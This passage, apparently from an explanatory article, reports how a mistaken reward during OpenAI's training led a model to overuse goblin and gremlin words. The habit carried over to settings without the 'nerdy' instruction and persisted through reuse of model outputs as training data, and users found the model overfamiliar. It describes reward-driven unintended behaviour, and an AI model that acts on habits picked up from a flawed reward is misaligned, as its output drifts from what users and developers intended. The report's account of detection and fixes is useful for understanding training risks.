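OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. It also found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised training data. When a developer reuses a model's responses in this way, habits caused by a mistaken reward can persist after the reward is removed. Any developer that keeps sampling from its latest model, as Meta did to keep its reward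 models accurate, faces this risk. Annotators can mark a bad habit down when they compare new responses, but if responses with that habit become training examples, the next model learns it.

Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to count them. These observations, rather than a falling test score, revealed the problem. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made both changes, a drop in goblin mentions won't show how much each contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress the mentions.
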